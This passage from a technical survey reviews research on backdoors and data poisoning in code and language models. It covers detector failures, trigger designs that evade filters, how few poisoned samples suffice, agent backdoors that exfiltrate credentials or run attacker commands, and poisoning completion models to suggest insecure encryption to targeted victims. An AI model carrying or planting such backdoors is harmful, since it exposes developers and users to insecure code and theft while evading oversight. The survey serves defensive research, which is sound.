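Spectral signatures found only 5–8% of the BADCODE samples and wrongly flagged 7–10% of the clean ones, doing about as well as random selection. They also found only 7–9% of the samples with dead-code triggers, so the result is stronger evidence of the detector's weakness than of an advantage to using names as triggers. Detection may have failed because the attacker leaves each poisoned sample in BADCODE with its true description, whereas a summarisation attack pairs thousands of unrelated functions with one sentence.

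Human readers did find BADCODE's triggers, which are hidden in names, harder to spot than dead code. Sun and colleagues gave six computer science undergraduates sets of 100 snippets, 25 of which contained a trigger. The students worked in two groups of three and decided by majority vote. Their F1 scores were 0.87 and 0.98 for dead code and ranged from 0.35 to 0.46 for BADCODE.

### Tuning the search

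One group of defenders replied that earlier researchers had used spectral signatures badly. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tests 28 settings of the method, which vary the number of singular vectors from 1 to 50, the model that supplies the representations and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). The researchers tried each setting on nine attacks against a Python summariser. At a poisoning rate of 1%, both the usual setting and the best one stopped all three kinds of trigger. At higher rates, the attack success rates after filtering were:

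| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammar | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammar | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

The study counts the usual setting as suboptimal in six of the nine attacks, though the success rate differs in only five. Across those six, the best setting lowered the success rate by an average of 42 points. The results also reverse the earlier ranking, since AFRAIDOOR is now the easiest attack to stop.

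Part of the conflict comes from how success is measured. The later study counts only the triggered inputs that the filter lets through, so a model that keeps its backdoor scores close to 100% even if the filter blocks most of them. That could explain why fixed triggers look nearly harmless in the 2023 results but almost unaffected by the defence in the later ones. It can't explain AFRAIDOOR's score of zero at 5%, because a model that never gives the target would score zero on either measure. The later study also removed more data than Yang and colleagues did and tried more singular vectors. Either change might have mattered, and an independent replication would be useful.

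The number of singular vectors mattered most at the 1% poisoning rate. Searches with ten or more reduced the attack's average success rate to 10.8%, while searches with three or fewer left it at 97.8%. This fits the formula for the added variance, since a rare trigger contributes little and its direction may rank well below the leading one. The researchers recommend using fewer vectors at higher poisoning rates, but the evidence for this is weak. The average differences were 6 points at 5% and less than 2 points at 10%, both smaller than the reported margins of error.

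The researchers picked the best settings after seeing the results, but a defender would have to choose one without knowing the attack. They suggest a rough way to estimate the poisoning rate, which is to test the model on a held-back part of the suspect data. That part will contain poisoned samples too, and a backdoored model will score well on them because its output matches the attacker's. In the experiments, this raised the BLEU score from 17.7 to about 26 when 10% of the data was poisoned. At 1%, the change was at most 1.8 points, too little to reveal much.

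The tuned settings worked less well on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder. At a poisoning rate of 1%, they reduced AFRAIDOOR's success rate from 25% to 12.5% and the grammar trigger's from 100% to 50%, but left the fixed trigger's at 100%. These figures are only a rough guide, because percentages this round probably mean that very few triggered inputs remained to be tested.

### Looking for unnatural code

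Other detectors look for code that nobody would normally write, without using the model's internal representations. The idea comes from ONION, a defence for ordinary text. ONION deletes each word in turn and uses a language model to measure whether the remaining text becomes more predictable. If it does, the deleted word may belong to a trigger.

ONION usually cleans inputs just before a model reads them, where it can work without finding the whole trigger. Yang and colleagues found that deleting only the most suspicious word blocked nearly all attacks with the fixed trigger. For the grammar trigger in summarisation, one deletion stopped only 3% of attacks, but five stopped more than 95%. AFRAIDOOR resisted ONION much better, and deleting more words made little difference. When ONION flagged as many words as the trigger contained, only 13% of them belonged to AFRAIDOOR's trigger, compared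 with 42% for the fixed trigger in summarisation.

ONION raises too many false alarms on training data. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, show a function in which deleting ordinary words such as "static" made the code more predictable, while deleting any single word of the dead-code trigger made it less predictable. Their detector, KillBadCode, therefore scores each word across the whole dataset. It first trains a simple language model on a small amount of trusted code to predict each word from the three before it. It then deletes every word in every suspect sample, one at a time, and adds up how much each word's removal improves predictability. A trigger's total grows because it looks odd in every function that contains it, whereas an ordinary word may look odd in just one. The detector then discards every sample that contains one of the top-scoring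 words.

The researchers tested five kinds of trigger on four tasks, with 1% of the training data poisoned. On average, KillBadCode found all the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 250,000 functions, removing the 2,500 poisoned ones would also discard about 20,500 clean ones. This loss is acceptable if clean data is plentiful, and models trained on the remaining data performed almost as well as before. For defect detection, the attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 33.5%, close to the 30.8% for an unpoisoned model.

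More powerful language models were worse detectors. When Sun and colleagues replaced the simple model with CodeLlama, a large model trained on code, it flagged 93% of clean samples and took 21 hours instead of 20 minutes. They argue that a large model uses the wider context to interpret an unfamiliar word, whereas the simple model does badly on anything it has not seen.

The perfect detection rate applies to triggers that reuse the same words. The main tests included neither AFRAIDOOR nor dead code written by a language model, the two kinds of trigger that vary most between samples. Adding up scores across the dataset should help least against these triggers, because no single word needs to appear often.

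### Triggers that add nothing unusual

A developer could defeat triggers based on names by replacing every name in the dataset with a standard one. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* recommends this, along with static analysis to remove dead code. However, replacing a variable name like "visitor_count" with "var_1" removes information that helps a summariser describe a function. The developer would also have to rename everything in each new input so that it resembles the training data.

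The study's own triggers survive both kinds of cleaning. They replace a common code pattern with a rarer equivalent, such as a "while" loop in place of a "for" loop. The attacker looks for a style rare enough in public code that the model associates it strongly with the target, but not so strange that a reviewer would question it. At a poisoning rate of 5%, these attacks often succeeded on more than 93% of triggered inputs. The average detection rate of automated detectors was more than 25% lower for these triggers than for inserted ones.

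Rewriting all the code in one uniform style would remove style triggers, but the researchers consider this impractical because there are too many possible variations. When they had a language model rewrite the code, it disrupted 63% of the style triggers on average, compared with more than 97% of the inserted ones.

More recent work applies the detectors to new problems. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) tests activation clustering and KillBadCode against "natural backdoors", trigger-like patterns that a model learns without an attacker. Filtering is poorly suited to these backdoors because the training data contains no planted samples to remove, so testing the trained model is more direct. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) attacks the search component that supplies a code-writing model with examples. For two of the chosen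 search words, a word-based detector with the same design as KillBadCode found every sample poisoned by older attacks, which supports the earlier results on repeated triggers.

The new attack in that study escaped detection by spectral signatures. Its designers conclude that their samples are mathematically indistinguishable from clean data in the representations that the method examines. The failed search doesn't prove this, because changing the settings made the method work in several of the tuning experiments. They also report that the detectors could not reliably find any of the attacks, old or new, when the attacker planted only ten samples, which is a harder problem for defenders.

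## How many poisoned samples a backdoor needs

Many of the attacks described so far used thousands of poisoned samples, more than most attackers could place in a dataset they don't control. Researchers usually reported the number of poisoned samples as a percentage of the training set, which implies that an attacker must plant more of them as the set grows. Several studies have since challenged that assumption by varying the size of the training set and the number of poisoned samples separately.

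An attacker decides how many poisoned functions to publish, while the developer decides how much other code to collect. The developer can therefore weaken the attack by adding clean data if its success depends on the poisoning rate, the share of training samples that are poisoned. If success depends on the number of poisoned samples instead, a large dataset gives no protection and offers attackers more places to put their samples.

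### The same rate with different results

Wang and colleagues trained code summarisers on Java datasets of two sizes, both with a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and got different results. When one function in 10,000 was poisoned, the attack never succeeded. When 20 in 200,000 were poisoned, the backdoor worked in two models, CodeT5 and CodeT5+, with all three kinds of trigger (fixed, grammar and model-written).

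The team chose 20 poisoned samples because an attacker who controls one ordinary repository could supply that many. The functions came from CodeSearchNet, a public dataset of code from popular open-source repositories, and half of the repositories in its Java part contributed at least 20 functions.

Most of the experiments used training sets of 10,000 functions, which were enough for the models to describe clean code about as well as their published versions did. At this size, the success rate rose from zero to above 80% between 3 and 9 poisoned functions for eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger. The exception was the third model, PLBART, with model-written triggers, where ten poisoned functions gave a success rate of only 9.4%. On CodeT5 with model-written triggers, the success rate was below 0.4% with five poisoned functions and 71% with eight.

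Poisoning fewer samples also made the backdoor less likely to activate by mistake. At poisoning rates under 1%, the false trigger rate stayed below 0.2% for CodeT5 and below 0.1% for CodeT5+. At a 10% poisoning rate, it reached 1.2% for CodeT5 and 0.7% for CodeT5+.

### What else changes the number

At a given poisoning rate, fixed triggers usually had the highest success rate, followed by grammar triggers and then model-written ones. But with 8 poisoned functions in 10,000, CodeT5 produced the target output on 71% of inputs with model-written triggers and on 51% of inputs with the fixed trigger.

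Wang and colleagues also varied one word of the fixed trigger, trying 96 words that each appeared in 0.1–1% of the training functions. Rarer words tended to work slightly better, with correlations between frequency and success ranging from −0.11 to −0.40 across the three models. Symbols that never appeared in the clean training code, such as Greek letters and emojis, beat the average success rate in 17 of 18 runs and almost never set off the backdoor by accident. They likely work well because the model has learned no other associations with them that could weaken the attacker's. A developer could also find such symbols easily, because few functions contain them.

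Longer triggers also made the attack more successful. With 5 poisoned functions in 10,000, CodeT5+ produced the target output on an average of 29.6% of inputs when the trigger had six to ten added words, and on 2.4% when it had one to five. However, length is not the only influence with so few poisoned samples. The ordinary fixed trigger is no longer than the shortest of these triggers, yet it succeeded on about 25% of inputs in the same model at the same poisoning rate.

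The number of epochs, or passes through the training data, had a less regular effect. With five poisoned functions, CodeT5 and PLBART showed almost no sign of a backdoor in the first three epochs. More training strengthened the backdoor but sometimes weakened it later. In CodeT5+, the fixed trigger's success rate fell from over 90% after four epochs to about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the five functions whole and so failed to recognise the trigger in other code.

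Users of a finished model can weaken a backdoor by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less likely words more often, but this helps mainly when the backdoor is already weak. In CodeT5, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved the success rate of fixed and grammar triggers when 5 of the 10,000 functions were poisoned. With 50 or more poisoned, the success rate changed by less than one percentage point. A higher temperature also makes the model's normal descriptions less predictable.

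Batch size, the number of samples the model processes each time it adjusts its weights, had a much larger effect. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the average success rate fell from above 80% with a batch size of 1 to below 5% with a batch size of 32. A poisoned function alone in its batch determines the whole adjustment, but in a batch of 32, up to 31 clean functions also shift the weights in other directions.

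Part of the drop may reflect weaker training. Ten epochs on 10,000 functions adjust the model 100,000 times at a batch size of 1 but only about 3,100 times at 32, and the study gives a single default learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. At a batch size of 32, PLBART scored only 2.7 BLEU-4 on clean code, compared with 18.3 in normal training, so it had barely learned to describe functions. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ stayed above 17, which makes them a fairer test.

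Wang and colleagues used a default batch size of 1, partly because it made the attacks most effective. They also note that developers with limited memory often have to use small batches.

### Twenty samples in 454,451

The study's abstract claims that 20 poisoned samples among 454,451, the full Java training set, successfully implant a backdoor. The attack success rates behind this claim, in per cent, are in the last row:

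| Poisoned samples | Training set | CodeT5, fixed | CodeT5, grammar | CodeT5, model-written | CodeT5+, fixed | CodeT5+, grammar | CodeT5+, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 51.4 | 42.4 | 71.1 | over 90 | over 90 | over 90 |
| 20 | 300,000 | 82.9 | 51.8 | under 2 | 61.1 | 10.3 | 49 |
| 20 | 454,451 | 2.16 | 14.1 | 0 | 2.94 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

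On the full dataset, only one combination had a success rate above 3%. A 2% success rate is still well above the false trigger rate, which stayed below 0.07% in the runs with 100,000 to 300,000 functions, so these models had probably learned something about the fixed trigger. A success rate of 0.02% could easily be an accident. An attacker with a backdoor that works 2% of the time would need many attempts, or enough access to the model to find a function on which it works.

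Twenty poisoned samples in 300,000 achieved a success rate above 80% only on CodeT5 with the fixed trigger, though the paper's conclusion states the result without those limits. PLBART isn't in the table because 20 samples had no effect on it in any training set of 100,000 functions or more.

PLBART's results fit the older view that the poisoning rate matters. The fixed trigger worked on 89.1% of its inputs with 8 poisoned functions in 10,000, but did worse with 20 in 100,000, a rate of only 0.02%. Attacks at that rate had also failed in the set of 10,000 functions.

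For the other two models, the poisoning rate is a poor predictor of whether a backdoor works. CodeT5 responded more often to the fixed trigger with 20 poisoned functions in 300,000 than with 8 in 10,000, although the rate was twelve times lower. If success required a constant rate of 9 in 10,000, the attacker would have needed 270 poisoned functions in the larger set. The number of poisoned functions needed to backdoor these models seems to grow with the dataset, but much more slowly.

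Wang and colleagues tried only 20 poisoned samples at the larger dataset sizes, so they didn't measure how the required number grows with dataset size. Fifty or a hundred might have been enough for the full dataset, and an attacker could supply a hundred functions from five ordinary repositories. They also report no tests that combine a large dataset with a larger batch size, so the very low numbers may apply only to developers who train with tiny batches.

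### Searching for eight samples among 10,000

Wang and colleagues also tested whether spectral signatures, which rank samples by how unusual their internal representations are, could find so few poisoned functions. The method removed none of the poisoned functions from a training set with 8 in 10,000 or from another with 20 in 300,000, even with the fixed trigger.

This roughly matches the formula for the added variance. If poisoned and clean samples differ by the same amount, the added variance is about 60 times smaller at a poisoning rate of 8 in 10,000 than at 5%, and about 700 times smaller at 20 in 300,000 than at 5%.

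However, the test was severe because the search removed only 1.5 times the true number of poisoned samples, or 12 functions from the first set and 30 from the second. A developer wouldn't know the true number and could reasonably discard far more. For example, removing the 500 most suspicious functions, or 5% of the data, would have eliminated all eight poisoned functions if they had ranked in that group. The study doesn't include their ranks.

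It also describes the search of 300,000 functions as impractical, because the computation required grew with the square of the number of samples. This limit may be specific to the implementation, since Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had already searched training sets of over 400,000 functions.

Wang and colleagues considered four other defences but ran none of them:

- Activation clustering had found less than 1.24% of the poisoned samples at a rate of 0.5% in earlier tests by Yang and colleagues.
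- OSeql, which removes parts of an input and watches how the model's confidence changes, works only on classification tasks.
- CodePurify looks for triggers in lines of code, so it would miss model-written triggers, which the team had placed inside comments.
- ONION may leave code that doesn't work after its deletions.

The last two reasons are not very convincing, because CodePurify could still have searched for the fixed and grammar triggers, and a summariser's training code never has to run. The study therefore shows only that one defence failed at one strict setting. The 2025 study of retriever backdoors provides some independent support, because its detectors couldn't reliably find ten planted samples either.

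### 250 documents in a large language model

In October 2025, a much larger study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues), reached a similar conclusion about general language models. The team trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and gave larger models more text, as is usual in practice. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and trained 72 models in all, three for each combination of settings.

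The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and several hundred random word fragments. The team measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's text. Text was visibly damaged at an increase of 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

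The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required a constant proportion of poisoned data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,000 documents.

"Near-constant" is a reasonable but loose description. The team tested no number of poisoned samples between 100 and 250, so the number required could have more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest without appearing in the results.

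Fine-tuning gave a similar picture over an even wider range. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, and it needed 50–90 poisoned samples to exceed 80% success whether the training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For that model they fitted the formula

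success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned samples. To keep the success rate constant as n grows, the attacker must keep 0.86^β × ln n constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples therefore takes only three or four more poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one may not hold for much larger datasets.

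Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned samples needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo from 90 to 20. The Llama runs used batches of 32, so the weak attacks at that batch size in the summariser study don't show that larger batches protect models in general.

The model needed more poisoned samples in total when many of them fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that training must adjust a model on poisoned data a certain number of times before the model learns the behaviour. This could also explain why the number of samples matters so much. When a large dataset contains few poisoned samples, nearly every one falls into a different batch, so the number of samples is close to the number of adjustments that involve them.

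The poisoning rate is still useful for measuring damage that has no trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training text at random and found that the models became worse at predicting clean text by roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. At very low rates, this damage is too small to notice. If a backdoor needs only a fixed number of samples, the poisoning rate falls as the dataset grows, so an attacker can hide the backdoor from ordinary accuracy tests.

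### Does the number carry over to code?

Souly and colleagues did not test code or agents that run commands, and they noted that more complex behaviours might need more data. A model can produce gibberish without understanding the input, just as a backdoored summariser can produce a static target. Dynamic targets needed far more poisoning than static ones in the 2020 experiments, which is some reason to doubt that 250 samples would be enough for every backdoor.

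Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a behaviour closer to code. They poisoned the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands. The target was a command that would download and run a program from the attacker. An attack counted as successful if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request:

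| Poisoned documents | Attack success rate after all training |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0% at all three sizes |
| 2,500 | 0–1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6–20.8% |

Each result comes from a single training run, and the results didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. With 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% and the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.8%.

The comparison with gibberish is also inexact because Souly and colleagues measured gibberish output during pre-training, whereas these agents had gone through three further stages of clean training. Those stages may have erased the backdoor, or the model may never have learned it. In either case, 250 documents were far too few to produce this behaviour in a finished agent.

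A fine-tuning study, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), more directly supports the idea that the number of poisoned samples matters, though it found a higher threshold. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model in 161 runs on conversations in which an agent carries out software tasks. The backdoor made the agent send the user's credentials to the attacker once the system date reached 2026. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations achieved 90% success, even when they made up nearly half of the training data. Success became common at about 1,000.

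The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in these runs, from 795 to 3,181 conversations, so they are weaker evidence about dilution than the earlier fine-tuning tests, where it varied a hundredfold. Chance strongly affects results near the threshold. In four runs with the same data but different random seeds, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, so a result from one run with very few poisoned samples may be unreliable.

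### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data can also make a backdoor harder to notice. In the runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, 36 models acquired the backdoor from training sets with at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones. Of these, 31 showed the hidden behaviour on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned conversations were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. Without enough clean examples, the agent learned to send the credentials even when the trigger was absent.

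In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor hardly appeared until they added clean data. They told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

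A simple equation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model explains the German by two things, the task of continuing a list and the name:

German = a × task + b × name

In the poisoned samples, the task and the name always appear together, so the data determine only the sum of their effects, a + b. Clarke and colleagues argue that training then tends to link the German to the task, and that this link has no effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody is asking for a list. The clean samples contain the task without the name or the German, so they push a towards zero and the model has to link the German to the name.

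With the total fixed at 30,000 samples, the attack's success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the samples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were poisoned. Unrelated clean data did not produce this effect. Adding more clean data also did not remove the need for a minimum number of poisoned samples.

These experiments did not include code models. A summariser's training set does contain the right kind of clean data, since most of its functions have the same format as the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. But each poisoned function is openly paired with the target description, so the contrast with clean functions is less necessary for learning the backdoor. In the summariser experiments, 20 samples became much less effective on the full dataset. The finding still matters for a developer who tests a suspicious source by fine-tuning a model on that source alone. The model might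 behave normally, but the same samples could create a backdoor when mixed with the rest of the training data.

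## Code completion models that suggest insecure code

To use a backdoored summariser or malware classifier, an attacker has to put the trigger into the code or file the model processes. With a completion model, the victim writes the input and the attacker may not know who the victim is, so the trigger has to be something that programmers write anyway.

Schuster and colleagues used as triggers the points where programmers make a choice that affects security, such as which encryption mode to use. Anyone using the backdoored model activates the backdoor on reaching such a point, without doing anything unusual.

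They argue that theirs was the first attack on code models that required poisoning. An attacker who controls the input can often fool a clean model by evasion, but evasion isn't possible when somebody else writes the input.

### Three insecure choices

The study tested one payload for each of three choices. For the encryption mode, the payload was ECB, which reveals when two blocks of data are identical.

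For the protocol that protects a network connection, the insecure choice was SSLv3. An attacker between a user and a website can exploit weaknesses in SSLv3 to steal login details. Programmers can easily choose SSLv3 by mistake because the option names are confusing. In 2020, the most common choice in Python was "PROTOCOL_SSLv23", which despite its name supports only protocols newer than SSLv2 and SSLv3. "PROTOCOL_SSLv3" looks almost the same and still appeared in a lot of old code.

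The third choice was the number of iterations in password-based encryption. A program turns a password into an encryption key by running a hash function many times. A thief who has the encrypted data can try passwords from a dictionary, but has to repeat all those runs for each guess, so a guess takes 1,000 times as much work with 1,000 iterations as with one. The payload was a number much smaller than 1,000, which is the minimum in the 2010 guidance that the study cites.

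A program with any of these flaws usually runs normally, so ordinary tests won't reveal the mistake. Programmers also make such mistakes without a model's suggestion. A reviewer of the paper pointed out to the researchers that two of the three real projects they used as case studies already misused encryption in other ways.

### What each kind of example does

The attacker builds the poisoned files from real ones. Into each file, the attacker inserts a line of code that makes the relevant choice, copied from a popular repository. In the bad examples, the attacker replaces the programmer's choice with the payload. The files have to be syntactically correct, because a developer could easily filter out broken code, but they don't have to work, since nobody runs the files in a training set.

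If the attacker adds only bad examples, the model might start to suggest ECB wherever a programmer uses the encryption library, even when the code calls for something else. The attacker can prevent this by adding files that use the library for other purposes and complete the code correctly. The researchers left these files out of one attack on GPT-2, and the model's accuracy on the library's other options fell from 21% to zero, which a programmer who used the library regularly might have noticed.

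An attack on a single victim also needs good examples, which make the same choice securely. Suppose an attacker wants to mislead only the programmers at one company, whose files all begin with the same copyright notice. The training data would then contain:

| Kind of example | Top of the file | What the code needs | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | The company's copyright notice | An encryption mode | ECB |
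| Good | No such notice | An encryption mode | CBC |
| Accuracy-preserving | No such notice | Something else from the encryption library | The correct option |

The good examples make the notice the only reliable sign that ECB comes next. Without them, the model could link ECB to every choice of encryption mode, whether or not the notice is present. Clean samples served the same purpose in experiments by Clarke and colleagues, who made a model link its German answers to a user's name.

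Most of the attacks used 800 examples of each kind. The researchers made all the examples from the same 800 files, so the poisoned data contained up to three slightly different copies of each file.

### Aiming at one victim

These models use only the code before the cursor, so the identifying text affects only suggestions made below it and has to be near the top of a file. Besides copyright notices, the researchers suggest using lines that name a particular developer and the names of modules that a project imports in most of its files. They tested the attack only on repositories, so its use against companies and individual developers is an extrapolation.

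Good identifying text appears in most of the victim's files and almost nowhere else. For Sugar Tensor, a machine-learning library, a line with the developer's email address appeared in 92% of the files. For basicRAT, a small program for controlling another computer, the best identifier was a common line about text encoding followed by an unusual arrangement of blank lines and an empty comment. This pattern, which has no obvious bearing on the choice of encryption mode, appeared in only about 0.1% of other files.

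Some projects are harder to identify. Three pieces of text were enough to cover over half the files in about 60% of more than 200 repositories, or 50% if the model ignored comments. The researchers also took the identifying text from the same files on which they tested the attack. A real attacker would have to take it from older files and assume that new ones start the same way, which is reasonable for copyright notices and core modules because they rarely change.

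The attacker could copy a company's notice from its public code. If the company's private files start with the same notice, the backdoor would also work in those files, where no outsider can see the result.

### Is this still a backdoor?

This attacker doesn't change any inputs, but the formal definition still applies if the trigger operation t can leave an input unchanged when it already contains the trigger, as Hussain and colleagues allow. The target operation is static because the attacker wants the model to suggest ECB regardless of the correct completion.

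The targeted attack is a backdoor in the full sense. Its trigger combines the identifying text with the security choice, so a programmer who makes the same choice in code without that text should get a secure suggestion. A tester who knew the text could treat inserting it as the operation t and compare the model's suggestions with and without it.

The untargeted attack is a borderline case of a backdoor. Everyone choosing an encryption mode gets the insecure suggestion, so the model has no normal behaviour on that question for the backdoor to depart from. The attack could equally be described as a flaw deliberately trained into the model.

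Choices of encryption mode appear in a developer's held-out test data, whereas dead-code triggers never do. But these choices appear in only about 2% of the repositories that the researchers used for training, so they have little effect on average accuracy. A developer who tested security choices separately would find the untargeted backdoor without knowing about the attack, but would miss a targeted one unless the test happened to include the victim's files.

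### Results of model poisoning

Schuster and colleagues attacked Pythia and GPT-2, two models that are now far out of date. Pythia processed a program's syntax tree, and Microsoft had released a version of it as an extension to its Visual Studio editor. GPT-2, a general language model with just over 100 million parameters, was the basis of several completion tools. They trained both models on 2,800 popular Python repositories, which took about 12 hours for GPT-2 and 15 for Pythia on one graphics card.

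For model poisoning, they fine-tuned the finished models on the poisoned examples. They then inserted security choices into real files that the models had not trained on and counted how often the insecure option was the top suggestion. The percentages before and after the attack were:

| Model | Payload | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack, victim's files | Targeted attack, other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
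| GPT-2 | ECB | 0 → 100 | 0 → 73.6 | 0 → 0.3 |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 2.2 → 93.0 | 3.4 → 69.6 | 3.0 → 0.8 |
| GPT-2 | Too few iterations | 0.6 → 100 | 0.8 → 71.5 | 0.4 → 0.1 |
| Pythia | ECB | 0 → 0.1 | 0 → 27.3 | 0 → 0.8 |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 0 → 92.7 | 0 → 58.2 | 0 → 3.3 |

(Pythia could not suggest numbers, so the attack on iterations doesn't apply to it.)

The targeted attacks on GPT-2 made the model slightly safer in files outside the targeted repositories. The average probability that it gave to ECB in those files fell from 7.7% to 0.3%, probably because of the good examples. Other users would therefore have had less reason to complain about insecure suggestions.

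Pythia's top suggestion resisted the untargeted ECB attack, but after the attack ECB appeared among its top five suggestions in every test file, up from 73%. Editors usually show about five suggestions, so a programmer who reads down the list could still pick ECB.

The attacks had little effect on ordinary completions. The share of cases in which the right answer was among the top five suggestions usually fell by less than one percentage point, and by two at most.

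### Results of data poisoning

For data poisoning, the researchers added the poisoned files to the training data and trained the models from scratch. This attacker has less power, because the poisoned examples are mixed with all the ordinary code. For the targeted attacks on GPT-2, the researchers raised the number of bad and good examples from 800 to 3,000 each.

| Model | Payload | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack, victim's files | Targeted attack, other files |
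|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | 0 → 100 | 0 → 49.5 | 0 → 22.0 |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 2.2 → 90.5 | 3.3 → 46.3 | 3.7 → 25.0 |
| GPT-2 | Too few iterations | 0.6 → 77.4 | 0 → 37.7 | 0.3 → 25.4 |
| Pythia | ECB | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 0 → 39.5 | 0 → 96.7 | 0 → 11.7 |

Untargeted attacks on GPT-2 remained strong, but targeted attacks were much less precise. The model suggested ECB first in about half of the victim's files and more than a fifth of everyone else's. This would expose the payload to thousands of other users, making the attack harder to hide. Accuracy on ordinary completions did not fall, so the developer's usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

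The targeted figures come from only three repositories per payload. That may explain the odd result for Pythia and SSLv3, where targeted data poisoning did better than both untargeted data poisoning and the supposedly stronger model poisoning.

These results are old, but researchers still use the attack as a baseline. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) includes it among ten attacks on CodeGen, a later family of completion models from Salesforce. The default setting has 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files.

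### Defences and what they cost

A developer could begin by looking for unusually large repositories. The 800 poisoned files contained about 180,000 lines of code on average, and only 1.5% of repositories were that large. But excluding repositories of that size would remove 42% of all the code in the training set. The attacker could also spread the files over several repositories.

Schuster and colleagues next tried MOSS, a tool that teachers use to catch copied programming assignments, to see whether the poisoned files resembled the victim's code. It matched an average of 42 lines, slightly fewer than the 46 it matched in randomly chosen files. Searching for text that identifies the victim would probably work much better. A company could look for its own copyright notice in strangers' repositories. The researchers expect this to work for one victim but point out that a model's developer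 can't do it for every possible victim, many of whom are unknown.

High confidence in a suggestion is not a reliable sign of poisoning either. Clean models are almost certain about many common patterns, and the researchers showed that an attacker can keep a poisoned model's confidence in the payload at around 50% by mixing secure examples with the insecure ones.

They also tested three defences developed for image classifiers. Activation clustering and spectral signatures use the model's internal representations to look for poisoned files. Fine-pruning removes the parts of the trained model that are least active on clean data, where a backdoor might be, and then fine-tunes the rest on trusted code.

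| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Found 73–100% of poisoned files | Flagged 34–88% of clean files |
| Spectral signatures | Found 39–100% of poisoned files | Flagged 18–90% of clean files |
| Fine-pruning, GPT-2 | Payload came first in at most 3.3% of attacked files, down from 46–100% | 1–2.5 points of top-five accuracy |
| Fine-pruning, Pythia with SSLv3 | Payload came first in 7–38% of attacked files, down from 40–97% | 5–7 points of top-five accuracy |

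The researchers gave the two detectors poisoned files from the attack itself, which no real developer would have. Even so, the detectors usually flagged too much clean code to be useful. The one partial success was spectral signatures on Pythia with SSLv3, which found at least 98% of the poisoned files but wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean ones, though a developer with plenty of data might accept losing that much clean data.

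Fine-pruning worked better than the paper's overall conclusion, that existing defences are "largely ineffective", might suggest. In GPT-2, it reduced insecure suggestions to roughly the level of a clean model. The researchers object that it lowers accuracy more than the attack does, and that programmers would notice. For a developer with good reason to suspect poisoning, losing two correct suggestions in every hundred may be acceptable. In Pythia, fine-pruning lowered accuracy far more and left much of the backdoor in place.

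A simpler defence is to scan the training files for known insecure code and remove it. This doesn't require any knowledge of the attack, since ECB and SSLv3 are widely recognised as insecure. It would also remove insecure code that programmers wrote by mistake, which a completion model shouldn't learn either. Gao and colleagues note that standard scanning tools could often detect the early attacks, and later attackers responded by hiding their payloads from such tools.

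### Buying a place in the training data

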